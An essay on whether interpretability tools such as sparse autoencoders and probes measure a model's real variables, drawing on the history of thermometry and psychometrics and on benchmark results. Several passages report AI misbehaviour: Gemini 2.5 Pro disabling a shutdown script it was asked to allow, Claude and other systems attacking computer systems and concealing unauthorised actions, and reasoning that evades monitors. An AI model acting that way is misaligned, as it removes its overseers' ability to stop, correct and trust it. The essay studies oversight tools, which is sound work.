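Chang tries to keep what is useful in Bridgman's approach. He argues that a concept has many uses besides measurement, and that a measurement procedure is valid if it fits with them. His example is the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who needed to know the temperature of kilns hot enough to vaporise mercury. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks at high temperatures and based a new scale on this. For a strict operationalist, the scale defined a new concept that needed no connection to the old one. But everyone, including Wedgwood, wanted to know how his degrees related to Fahrenheit's. By his conversion, his air furnace reached 21,877°F.

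Critics had no thermometer that worked in the kiln, but they could still tell that something was wrong with Wedgwood's converted scale. The chemist John Frederic Daniell observed that silver melts soon after it becomes bright red. The converted scale put its melting point four and a half times higher than red heat. Everyday knowledge of fires, crucibles and melting metal connected the two temperature ranges. The critics' own instruments were no better established than Wedgwood's, and according to the NYU notes, the main point in their favour was that they agreed with each other.

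*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also cites Bridgman for its starting principle, that what researchers observe in a network depends partly on the operations and assumptions they use to observe it. For example, activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations during a run, can give different results depending on how researchers corrupt the input and which metric they choose. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the measurement procedure as part of the evidence.

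Hu and colleagues don't adopt Bridgman's theory of meaning. In their other principles, they tell researchers to ask whether the model uses the information found in it, what role a component plays and which findings hold across different conditions. These questions make sense only if the model has a mechanism that researchers can get right or wrong. Hu and colleagues also expect researchers to revise their original choice of what to study, which is closer to Chang's epistemic iteration than to operationalism.

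### Fixed points in the world

On Chang's coherentist view, a new measure is an improvement if it better meets the standards of the practice it belongs to, such as consistency and precision. Nobody can check the results against the world independently of the practice. In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac (2019) accepts this account of how measurement develops but argues that successful measurement still reveals something independent of human interests.

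His first reason is that methods with different assumptions can reach the same value. Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, is an example. Jean Perrin worked it out from the random jiggling of small particles in a fluid, known as Brownian motion. Robert Millikan measured the charge $e$ of one electron by watching drops of oil, then divided the known charge $F$ of a mole of electrons by it:

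$$N_A = \frac{F}{e}$$

Perrin used Brownian motion as evidence, while Millikan treated it only as a source of noise. Both assumed that matter consists of particles, so Isaac does not count their agreement as evidence for that. But neither assumed the value of the constant, and they arrived at similar values.

The other reason is precision. In the late 19th century, physicists typically obtained Avogadro's constant to two or three significant figures with any one method, and by 2014 they had more than nine. Isaac argues that convention can't produce this gain in precision. Biologists can choose whether to count dinosaurs as birds, but no choice of categories changes the difference between 354 and 360.5. Repeated measurements converge only if what people are measuring is stable enough.

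Isaac's fixed-point realism holds that successful measurements represent stable points in the world and the distances between them, such as the gap between the freezing point of oxygen and the boiling point of water. The position does not depend on any theory of what temperature is, so the points would survive a revolution in physics.

On this account, convergence means more than Chang allows, but only under strict conditions. Isaac excludes procedures that only sort things into categories, because researchers can adjust the categories to preserve agreement. Much of interpretability is sorting of this kind. A researcher who calls something a "deception feature" can widen or narrow "deception" when a new example doesn't fit. But if two methods predict how much an intervention will raise the probability of a particular word, researchers can measure how far each prediction is from the result.

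### Intelligence tests

Intelligence testing also began without a standard, but it has no equivalent of Thomson's scale. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". Boring meant this as a starting definition that psychologists could extend after further observation, though people often quote it as pure operationalism.

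The tests had already passed something like Regnault's comparison. Boring reported that people's scores changed little when they repeated a test, and that a second test showed approximately the same differences between them. This consistency did not show what the tests measured. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that people can easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a ruler because its results are numbers. He wrote that people had learned to isolate length in any object, whether soldiers or bricks. Psychologists still dispute whether mental attributes are quantities or allow only comparisons of more and less, according to *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*.

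Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) proposes a way to validate a test when no accepted standard exists. The researcher states how the construct, meaning the attribute the test is supposed to reflect, should relate to other constructs and to observable behaviour, and then checks those predictions. Cronbach and Meehl call this system of relations a nomological network. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

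They use the thermometer to show how people can come to trust a measure over the standard that first justified it. They also give the example of the Binet intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because its scores tended to match teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would trust the score and look for why the teachers had misjudged the child.

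Another of their examples resembles how researchers name features. Suppose a psychologist finds that scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and similarities tests rise and fall together, and interprets the common factor as skill with words. People with low scores also have trouble expressing their ideas and following complex directions, which supports this interpretation. Then a test of arranging blocks, with instructions given in mime, is found to depend strongly on the same factor. The verbal interpretation now looks doubtful, although it fitted every earlier result. Similarly, when a researcher names an SAE feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, the name may fit all of those texts and still be wrong, which might only become clear when someone tries a different kind of text.

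The method is only as good as the network of predictions. In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom writes that the network in psychology is so loose that "nomological sketchwork" would be a better name, because a vague theory is consistent with too many interpretations. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set a simpler and stricter requirement. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A high correlation with other tests doesn't establish either condition.

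The deception probe trained on role-play apparently failed this requirement, because its score varied with superficial cues rather than with deception. Steering tests a different requirement, that changing a direction affects the model's behaviour, whereas Borsboom and colleagues ask whether the variable in question makes the reading change. A feature method needs to meet both requirements, because a direction that influences deception but also responds to many other things would be a poor detector of deception.

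Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of differences between people does not justify causal claims about what happens inside any one person. Similarly, a probe's accuracy summarises differences across many inputs and does not show how the model processed any one of them. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over psychologists here because they can run a model twice on the same input and change one internal quantity the second time.

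### Counterparts in interpretability

Most steps in the history of thermometry have a rough counterpart in work on feature methods:

| Thermometry | Feature methods |
|---|---|
| Touch | People's labels for what a text contains |
| Fixed points | Models or test data whose variables researchers already know |
| Rival liquids | Rival designs, such as TopK and JumpReLU SAEs |
| Regnault's comparison | Repeated training of one design with incidental details changed |
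| Thomson's absolute scale | No established counterpart |

Othello-GPT comes close to being a fixed point because the state of the board is known. But researchers first labelled the board wrongly, as "black" and "white", and Othello-GPT, like the boiling point of water, became a useful standard only after more work. It also covers a narrow range, so a method that recovers the Othello board may fail on a large language model, just as Regnault's comparisons up to 340°C did not establish what would hold in Wedgwood's hotter kilns.

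The closest match to Regnault's comparison is training the same SAE design several times from different random starting points, since the SAE's starting point should not affect what the model computes. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features vary between runs while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. By Regnault's standard, researchers should therefore trust the subspaces more than the individual features.

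Regnault could assume that a body has only one temperature, so any disagreement meant that at least one instrument was wrong. A model may have more than one correct list of variables, as an electrical circuit does, so two SAEs can differ without either being wrong. A fair comparison therefore has to allow for differences that disappear when a researcher translates one SAE's variables into the other's. The researcher has to specify the permitted translations in advance, because with enough freedom to translate, almost any two SAEs would agree.

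The runs may also share a mistake. In the merged "comma" feature example, the sparsity penalty rewards every run for absorbing part of "punctuation", so all the runs could agree on the wrong feature. Regnault's air thermometers could likewise have shared an error. Physicists addressed this problem by comparing instruments that worked on different principles, as Pouillet did. Probes and SAEs work on somewhat different principles, because a probe depends on labels and an SAE depends on sparsity. Two SAE designs that differ only in their activation function are much more alike.

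The choice of comparison measure matters as well. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control*, Grujičić and Illari report that when neuroscientists compare artificial networks with the brain, different similarity measures pick out different mechanisms as relevant, and that researchers seldom give a careful theoretical reason for their choice. Regnault and his rivals, by contrast, at least agreed to compare two readings by subtracting one from the other. Grujičić and Illari also describe an experiment by Bashivan and colleagues, who used a network to design images that would drive chosen sites in a monkey's visual cortex beyond their usual maximum activity. The images worked, which showed that the network was useful for prediction and control. But Grujičić and Illari conclude that the mechanism remains underdetermined, partly because attempts to locate particular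 operations in particular parts of the brain contradict each other.

### The missing theory

Thermodynamics gave physicists a definition of temperature that did not depend on any instrument, and laws connecting temperature to heat, work and pressure. A faulty thermometer would then also produce errors in these other quantities, and physicists could calculate how to correct it. No comparable theory exists for features. The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to look for more directions than neurons, but it does not specify which directions are the model's variables.

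Natural latents have the right form, since their definition refers to probabilities and not to any feature method. But the conditions are hard to meet in ordinary text. Researchers would also need an equivalent of the Joule–Thomson experiments, a practical way to calculate from the definition how far a given SAE is off and in which direction.

Researchers can already correct some errors that come from the tool itself, such as the underestimated feature strengths in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. That correction required understanding how the SAE was trained, but no theory of the language model. It is like allowing for the expansion of the glass in a mercury thermometer, which makes the readings more consistent without establishing that mercury expands evenly.

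Refinement can be useful even before there is a theory. Regnault did his comparisons while physicists still disagreed about what heat was, and Thomson used Regnault's observations to calculate his first absolute scale. But Regnault had chosen a test that required almost no assumptions about temperature, so his results remained useful when the theory changed. Scores based on human labels are less likely to last. If the labels turn out not to match the model's variables, as happened with "black" and "white", researchers may have to reconsider every choice between methods that they based on those scores.

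## Refining by task: the case for it and the main objection

Task scores can show researchers that they were wrong about a tool, but may or may not also lead them to the variables a model computes with. The best-known advocates of refining by task, at Google DeepMind, argue only that tasks help researchers correct their mistakes. Leo Gao, who led the work on TopK SAEs, goes further, arguing that successive corrections can bring features closer to the model's own. John Wentworth, co-author of *Natural Latents*, expects this kind of trial and error to fail.

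### The pragmatic proposal

DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible. In December 2025 it announced a change of approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) advises researchers to start with a North Star, a goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, such as finding evidence that a model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Such a goal usually concerns future models, so researchers then choose a proxy task on current ones. A proxy task is good if success on it would make them more confident that they were closer to the North Star.

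They should then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop something new only when these fail. In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a list of maths problems on a computer. The researchers told the model that it would shut down if it requested the next problem, and they left the shutdown script where the model could disable it. The model sometimes disabled the script, even after they had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations.

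Testing a prediction can serve as a proxy task, even without a benchmark. Researchers who think they understand a mechanism can predict what a particular intervention will do and then try it. The team also allows open-ended exploration for a limited time, with an internal target of knowing within two weeks whether a direction shows promise.

The argument for refining interpretability tools by task performance is that researchers easily fool themselves, and a task with an objective result makes that harder. Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't claim that methods selected this way will recover the model's own concepts. They think that networks have some legible structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, and that interpretability has made little progress on the heuristics. They argue that a very incomplete understanding can still be useful. They concede that complete reverse engineering might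 work with more time, and they warn that optimising too hard for a proxy task will overfit to its quirks.

Some critics think the proposal would discourage the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for. The team accepts this may be true, but expects researchers to do plenty of curiosity-driven work anyway because they enjoy it.

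### Better scores, little learned

The team's main evidence is its own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 working on them and found designs that reduced reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Nanda, Engels and colleagues later said that the first six months taught them little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable. Zero error would have been a clear success, but nobody expected it, and they had no way to infer from a smaller error what an SAE could do.

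They learned more from a prediction that could fail. If SAE features correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should pick up fewer accidental patterns in its training data and so work better on unfamiliar data. In March 2025 the team published a test of this prediction on a safety problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. It compared ordinary linear probes, which use the whole activation vector, with probes restricted to a few SAE features, on kinds of prompt absent from the training data.

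The ordinary probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but they were clearly worse than ordinary probes on the unfamiliar ones. Adapting the SAEs to chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

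The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. It still considers SAEs useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a labelled dataset.

Reconstruction can still be a good objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Although both were trained only for accurate reconstruction, the descriptions grew more informative during training on the paper's tests, in all three Claude models examined. Showing this took separate evaluations, because it would not have been visible from reconstruction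 error alone.

### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

A larger study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), tested the same prediction on many concepts with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. Engels, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and the pragmatic proposal, so the two are not independent judgements of SAEs.

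For each task, the researchers recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model, at the last token of each text. They chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those features. They compared this with five standard methods applied directly to the activations.

With enough methods and datasets, some SAE probe will do best on some dataset by luck. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would improve results on new test data for a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the probes would have slightly lowered average test performance.

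They then made the tasks harder, since a good set of concepts should help most when data are poor. They used as few as two training examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the training labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression.

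One of those tasks was to detect whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature separated the two classes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the feature's AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature responded most strongly to the English phrase and did not respond to the French one.

Several apparent successes disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the competing methods. On the full set of tasks, SAE probes beat the baselines only 2.2% of the time. Earlier work had combined SAE features from all the tokens in a text, and when the researchers did this on 60 tasks, the win rate rose to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers gave the baselines a learned way to combine tokens too, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%.

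These results count against a practical claim about SAEs, but they are weaker evidence about the model's ontology. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a list of the model's true variables might give only a small advantage in probing. An ordinary probe can form any linear combination of the activations, so if the model stores a variable along a direction, the probe can learn that direction from labelled examples without a dictionary. Even a correct dictionary could therefore match or underperform the baselines.

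### AxBench

Steering should be a more direct test, because it depends on what a direction does to the model's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at both detecting concepts and steering. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from published descriptions of the SAE features themselves. For each concept, another language model wrote texts that expressed it, and the researchers trained the competing methods on 144 labelled examples.

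To measure steering, they added each method's direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated how well the answer incorporated the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$), each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives an overall score of zero. A method therefore gains nothing by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the question. These are the averages over the four layers:

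| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
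| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, and a direction computed by subtracting two averages beat the SAE at both steering and detection. A classifier that only counted words also beat the SAE at detection when the researchers relied on the published descriptions.

The last two rows use the same dictionary, but detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the best feature for each concept. Much of the original deficit therefore came from inaccurate descriptions of features, and Wu and colleagues accept that automated labelling partly explains the SAEs' poor performance. If a feature is labelled "bridges" but actually tracks famous landmarks, it will fail a test on bridges even if the model computes with landmarks.

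Selecting features that were better at detection slightly lowered the steering score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later improved the selection and labelling with a supervised procedure, and SAEs then came close to LoRA's steering performance on the same benchmark. That is a large improvement, although LoRA was well behind prompting in the original comparison. It also reverses part of a widely cited negative result without changing what an SAE is. A task score depends on the dictionary, the feature descriptions and how researchers select features, so someone who discards a dictionary because of a low score may be blaming it for poor descriptions or selection.

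The benchmark's detection and steering tasks also favor different directions as the representation of a concept. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but worse than SAEs at steering. A loop that selected for detection would therefore keep a different method from one that selected for steering.

### Gao's case for convergence

Gao, in a reply to Wentworth, argues that refinement leads to the model's variables, which none of these studies argues. The argument starts from the assumption behind SAEs, that only a few of the model's variables are active at a time. Gao agrees that this is a crude guess, far too weak to determine what the variables are, and that increasing sparsity beyond some point does harm.

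But Gao thinks SAE features are closer to the true ones than neurons are, even though sparsity is a crude guess. If researchers had to be almost completely right before they could make any progress, training should have found a meaningless dictionary, since many different dictionaries are sparse and most of them would be meaningless. He then added a second constraint, that each variable should interact with only a few others, and thinks this brought the features closer again. If the world has natural abstractions (concepts that any good learner would tend to find), researchers should at least try adding constraints slowly, checking each time whether the model becomes easier to understand.

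Gao's claim about convergence is cautious. He says the evidence rules out the strongest version of Wentworth's view, but he doesn't say it guarantees success.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The second constraint comes from experiments that Gao and other OpenAI researchers published in 2025. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron is connected to every entry in the main list of activations. The researchers trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then found the circuit for each of a set of simple tasks by removing as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do the task.

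The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One of them closes Python strings, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that they began with. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening mark, one detecting that it is a quotation mark and the other registering which kind. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. According to Gao, circuits like this used to require a large, tangled set of SAE features.

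Training with useful levels of sparsity is 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than ordinary training. Gao considers that range pessimistic because the team focused on making the method work and hardly tried to make it fast. He doubts that the method will ever match the best conventional training, but argues that an interpretable model as capable as GPT-3 would teach researchers a great deal even if nobody could afford to build a larger one.

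### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth agrees that there is something to find, since he thinks the world, and any network trained on it, divides quite cleanly into natural parts. He objects to guessing what those parts are. In an imaginary dialogue, he compares this to drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city or at any existing map. If the map is wrong, changing a few streets without looking won't correct it.

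The first researcher in the dialogue proposes networks shaped like decision trees, which are easy to read. Wentworth answers that people have tried this with random forests, which combine many decision trees. Random forests were popular in the 2000s, but they performed poorly by today's standards and were still hard to interpret. Each tree consists of simple steps, but the world isn't organised as a decision tree.

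The second researcher proposes sparsity, and Wentworth partly agrees, because the world does contain a lot of sparse structure. But to build a working method, someone also has to choose how to measure sparsity, which activations to make sparse, in which architecture, and what other terms to include in the loss. The observation that the world is sparse doesn't support any one of these choices over the alternatives. Wentworth wants evidence for each detail strong enough to rule out the other options.

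The researcher then argues, much as Gao does, that if natural concepts are robust, a roughly correct guess should be close enough, and iteration can improve it. Wentworth replies that anyone with feedback good enough to get that close would already have a much clearer picture than researchers do now. When a guess about the ontology is wrong, the network just looks like a mess, so the researcher learns one bit of information, that the guess failed, and nothing about the right answer. There are far too many possible answers to search one bit at a time, and patching a failed method mostly adds to the mess.

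Another participant in the discussion gave an example from several months spent making a DNA language model more interpretable. This researcher hoped to find one neuron for each of two well-known motifs, CRP and FNR, which are palindromes 22 base pairs long. Instead, the researcher found a group of neurons that each responded to a single position within the palindromes. The model handled CRP well without needing a single direction to represent the whole motif. The most helpful tool was a plot of the similarity between activations at each pair of positions, which didn't assume any particular kind of feature. Many of the neurons were easy to interpret in hindsight, but the researcher could not have guessed beforehand what they would be.

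### Whether partial success shows the way

Gao's argument rebuts the claim that only a nearly perfect guess can help, but it doesn't show that further constraints will lead all the way to the model's variables. An approach can bring early improvements and still lead somewhere else, as Chang says of alchemy. For example, a moderate activation sparsity penalty separates concepts that share neurons, but a stronger one encourages merged features such as "comma". Increasing the penalty therefore first brings the dictionary closer to the model and then moves it away.

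Researchers would need a way to tell which side of that point they were on. The evidence that features have become "closer" is largely that people find them easier to understand and that circuits have become smaller. Both would also happen if the constraints pushed the results towards concepts that suit people.

This is especially difficult for the weight-sparse models because the researchers trained them from scratch. The quotation mark circuit is in the sparse model, and an ordinary model may close strings differently. Gao calls the need for new models an unfortunate side effect, and the team has early results from linking sparse models to existing ones.

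In the same discussion, another participant argued that a constraint hurts performance only if it prevents training from finding the right variables, and that a constraint matching the true ontology would make learning easier. If so, a hundredfold loss of efficiency suggests that extreme weight sparsity is the wrong constraint, or at least that researchers are applying it too strongly. Gao would attribute part of the loss to poor engineering. Better engineering should remove most of the loss if Gao is right, but a large loss would remain if the constraint doesn't match the model's ontology.

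Recent work has also challenged the first step of Gao's argument, that SAE features are closer to the model's variables than neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata proposed that most neurons are already interpretable. He had helped find the best-known evidence for superposition, in the image model InceptionV1, and now thinks that he and others misread it. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after he retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, without changing its size or data. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job and about 7% have two related ones.

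Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how much weight weak activations get and what counts as one job. Christopher Potts, one of the AxBench researchers, considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

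Neurons do have some practical support, however. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons could steer open models about as well as trained methods, without any training or labels of their own. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison in Gao's first step rests partly on the tools and models of 2023, so it may have underestimated neurons, though good steering doesn't prove that they are the model's variables.

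Cammarata's results also suggest that Wentworth may be too pessimistic. Engineers had introduced the architectural changes to help deep layers learn, and the neurons became easier to interpret as a side effect. If that holds up, the changes made a network both better at its task and easier to understand without anyone first working out its ontology.

### How much a score reveals

Wentworth's "one bit" is correct for a test that a method simply passes or fails. Choosing the best of $N$ candidates provides at most

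$$\log_2 N \text{ bits,}$$

so a contest between eight SAE designs provides at most three. It may provide much less. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 on their probing tasks, and the newer ones did slightly better in standard conditions, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. By that measure, more than a year of refinement had made no detectable difference.

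Three bits is very little compared with what a dictionary contains. An SAE with 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, has about 37 million numbers in its decoder alone. But training calculates those numbers from a huge number of activations, so most of the information comes from the model itself. The refinement loop only has to choose the training objective and the architecture.

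Suppose this requires 20 yes-or-no decisions, giving $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible designs. If each decision affects the score independently, a researcher can settle them one at a time in 20 comparisons. If an option helps only in combination with the right choices elsewhere, the researcher may have to test a large share of the million designs. Gao's programme of adding one constraint at a time assumes something close to the first case. Wentworth's "mess" describes the second, where a mostly right design scores no better than an entirely wrong one. SAEs seem to fall in between, since sparsity helped before the other details were right, but the best amount of sparsity depends on the rest of the design.

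The way a feature fails can also give researchers more than one bit of information. When the "living room" feature failed on French sentences, they learned that it tracked an English phrase, which suggested looking for a feature that responds in several languages. Similarly, the female-words feature's failure on "Lily" pointed to a specific fault, absorption, which the Matryoshka design reduced.

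In both cases, though, the researchers knew what the feature should have done. They could translate "living room" because they already had the concept, and they knew that Lily is a girl's name. For a variable that nobody has named, they wouldn't know which translation to try or which missing activation counted as an error. As Wentworth fears, they would then learn little from a poor score except that something was wrong. Task feedback is therefore most informative for concepts people already have, and a loop that depends on it will improve fastest on those.

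### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, long the most prominent supporter of complete decomposition, announced that it too had shifted its efforts (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

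One reason to refine by task is that Anthropic now needs interpretability in everyday safety work to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect alignment. It also needs to investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Explaining such an incident often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

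Another reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey therefore wants to develop monitors that read activations directly.

These reasons concern urgency and don't show that decomposition had failed. A laboratory could make the same decision even if it expected complete decomposition to succeed in ten years. DeepMind's team, by contrast, cited disappointing results. The two teams also use tasks differently. According to DeepMind's team, Lindsey's group explores a model freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check, because it is wary of letting them direct the research.

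The advice to try simple methods first also becomes less useful as models write down less of their reasoning. DeepMind's researchers could explain why Gemini resisted shutdown because the model had written down what it was trying to do. If it hadn't, they would have had to rely on its activations, and a feature that merely matched their own idea of its motives could have led them to the wrong explanation.

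## Choosing tasks: what they can and cannot pin down

A refinement loop can choose between two tools only if they score differently on some task. Many pairs never do, even when one tool reports the model's variables and the other reports mixtures of them. Whether a benchmark separates such a pair depends on its tasks and on how many features each task's classifier may use.

### Two tools for two variables

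Suppose a model computes with two variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tool A has two units, which report $z_1$ and $z_2$. Tool B also has two units, which report their normalised sum and difference:

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

If a linear classifier can use both units, the two tools always score the same. Since $z_1 = (u+v)/\sqrt 2$ and $z_2 = (u-v)/\sqrt 2$, any weighted sum of A's units is also a weighted sum of B's, so the two classifiers make the same predictions on every input, and more test data would not distinguish the tools.

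The tie breaks when the classifier may use only one unit. If the task is to say whether $z_1$ is positive, tool A is always right. Tool B has to use $u$ or $v$, and each has a correlation of 0.707 with $z_1$ (ignoring sign). Two such normal variables with correlation $\rho$ have the same sign with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin 0.707}{\pi} = 0.75,$$

so tool B is right 75% of the time. For the sign of $z_1 + z_2$ the results reverse. For a task halfway between the two, neither tool has an advantage:

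| Task: the sign of | A, one unit | B, one unit | Either tool, both units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| $z_1 + z_2$ | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| $0.92\,z_1 + 0.38\,z_2$ | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |

A sparse score is therefore higher for the tool whose units make the chosen tasks simple. If 60% of a benchmark's tasks concern $z_1$ or $z_2$ alone and 40% concern their sum or difference, A averages 90% and B 85%. If the proportions are swapped, B scores higher, although the model is the same. Real SAE benchmarks often use sparse scores, such as how well the single best feature predicts a label.

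### Learning from the data alone

In this example, researchers can't avoid the dependence on tasks by finding the variables from the activations alone. The sum and difference are also independent standard normal variables, so plots of tool A's and tool B's outputs over many inputs are both round clouds of points.

The same problem arises for other distributions, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved. Take any two or more independent variables $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ with a probability density. There are then infinitely many reversible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$ and

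$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere.}$$

The second condition means that every new variable depends on every old one. The map from $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(u, v)$ is one such function, since its four derivatives are all $\pm 0.707$. If the variables aren't normally distributed, one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate them and convert back.

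Suppose a method recovers $z$ perfectly from data such as images. The same images could equally have come from the variables $f(z)$, and the method's answer is completely mixed relative to those variables. The method's only input is the images, which fit both accounts, so it must be wrong on one of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not solve this.

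Further assumptions can distinguish the two tools. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ were spread evenly between −1 and 1, tool A's plot would be an upright square and tool B's a square standing on one corner. A researcher who knew that the variables were independent and that a tool could only mix them linearly would then recognise B's units as mixtures. Independent component analysis (ICA), a classical statistical method, uses this principle to separate mixed signals. SAEs instead assume that few variables are active at a time. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs both a built-in preference for some solutions and data for which those solutions are right.

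They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images whose underlying properties, such as shape and position, were known. They used six methods, each with six settings, and 50 random starting points for each setting. The starting point and the setting seemed to matter more than the method. Some models separated the properties well, but they found no reliable way to pick those models out without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on other images. A refinement loop needs a way to make this choice when it decides which candidate to keep.

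The theorem applies when the only evidence is samples of the data, as when an SAE is trained on recorded activations. Interpretability researchers can also read the model's weights and change its activations, so they have evidence the theorem doesn't cover.

### Learning from many sparse tasks

Tasks can also supply the missing evidence. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) considers a collection of tasks that all depend on the same $m$ variables, $f(x)$. Each task has its own weight matrix $W$, and its labels follow a distribution $p(y;\, W f(x))$. Most tasks use only a few of the variables, so most columns of their $W$ are zero.

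They first proved the general form of the tie between tools A and B. If a tool reports $\hat f(x) = L f(x)$, where $L$ is any invertible matrix, the best predictors built on $\hat f$ and on $f$ give identical predictions. With unlimited data, the best weights for the tool are $W L^{-1}$. For tool B and the task $z_1$, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}.$$

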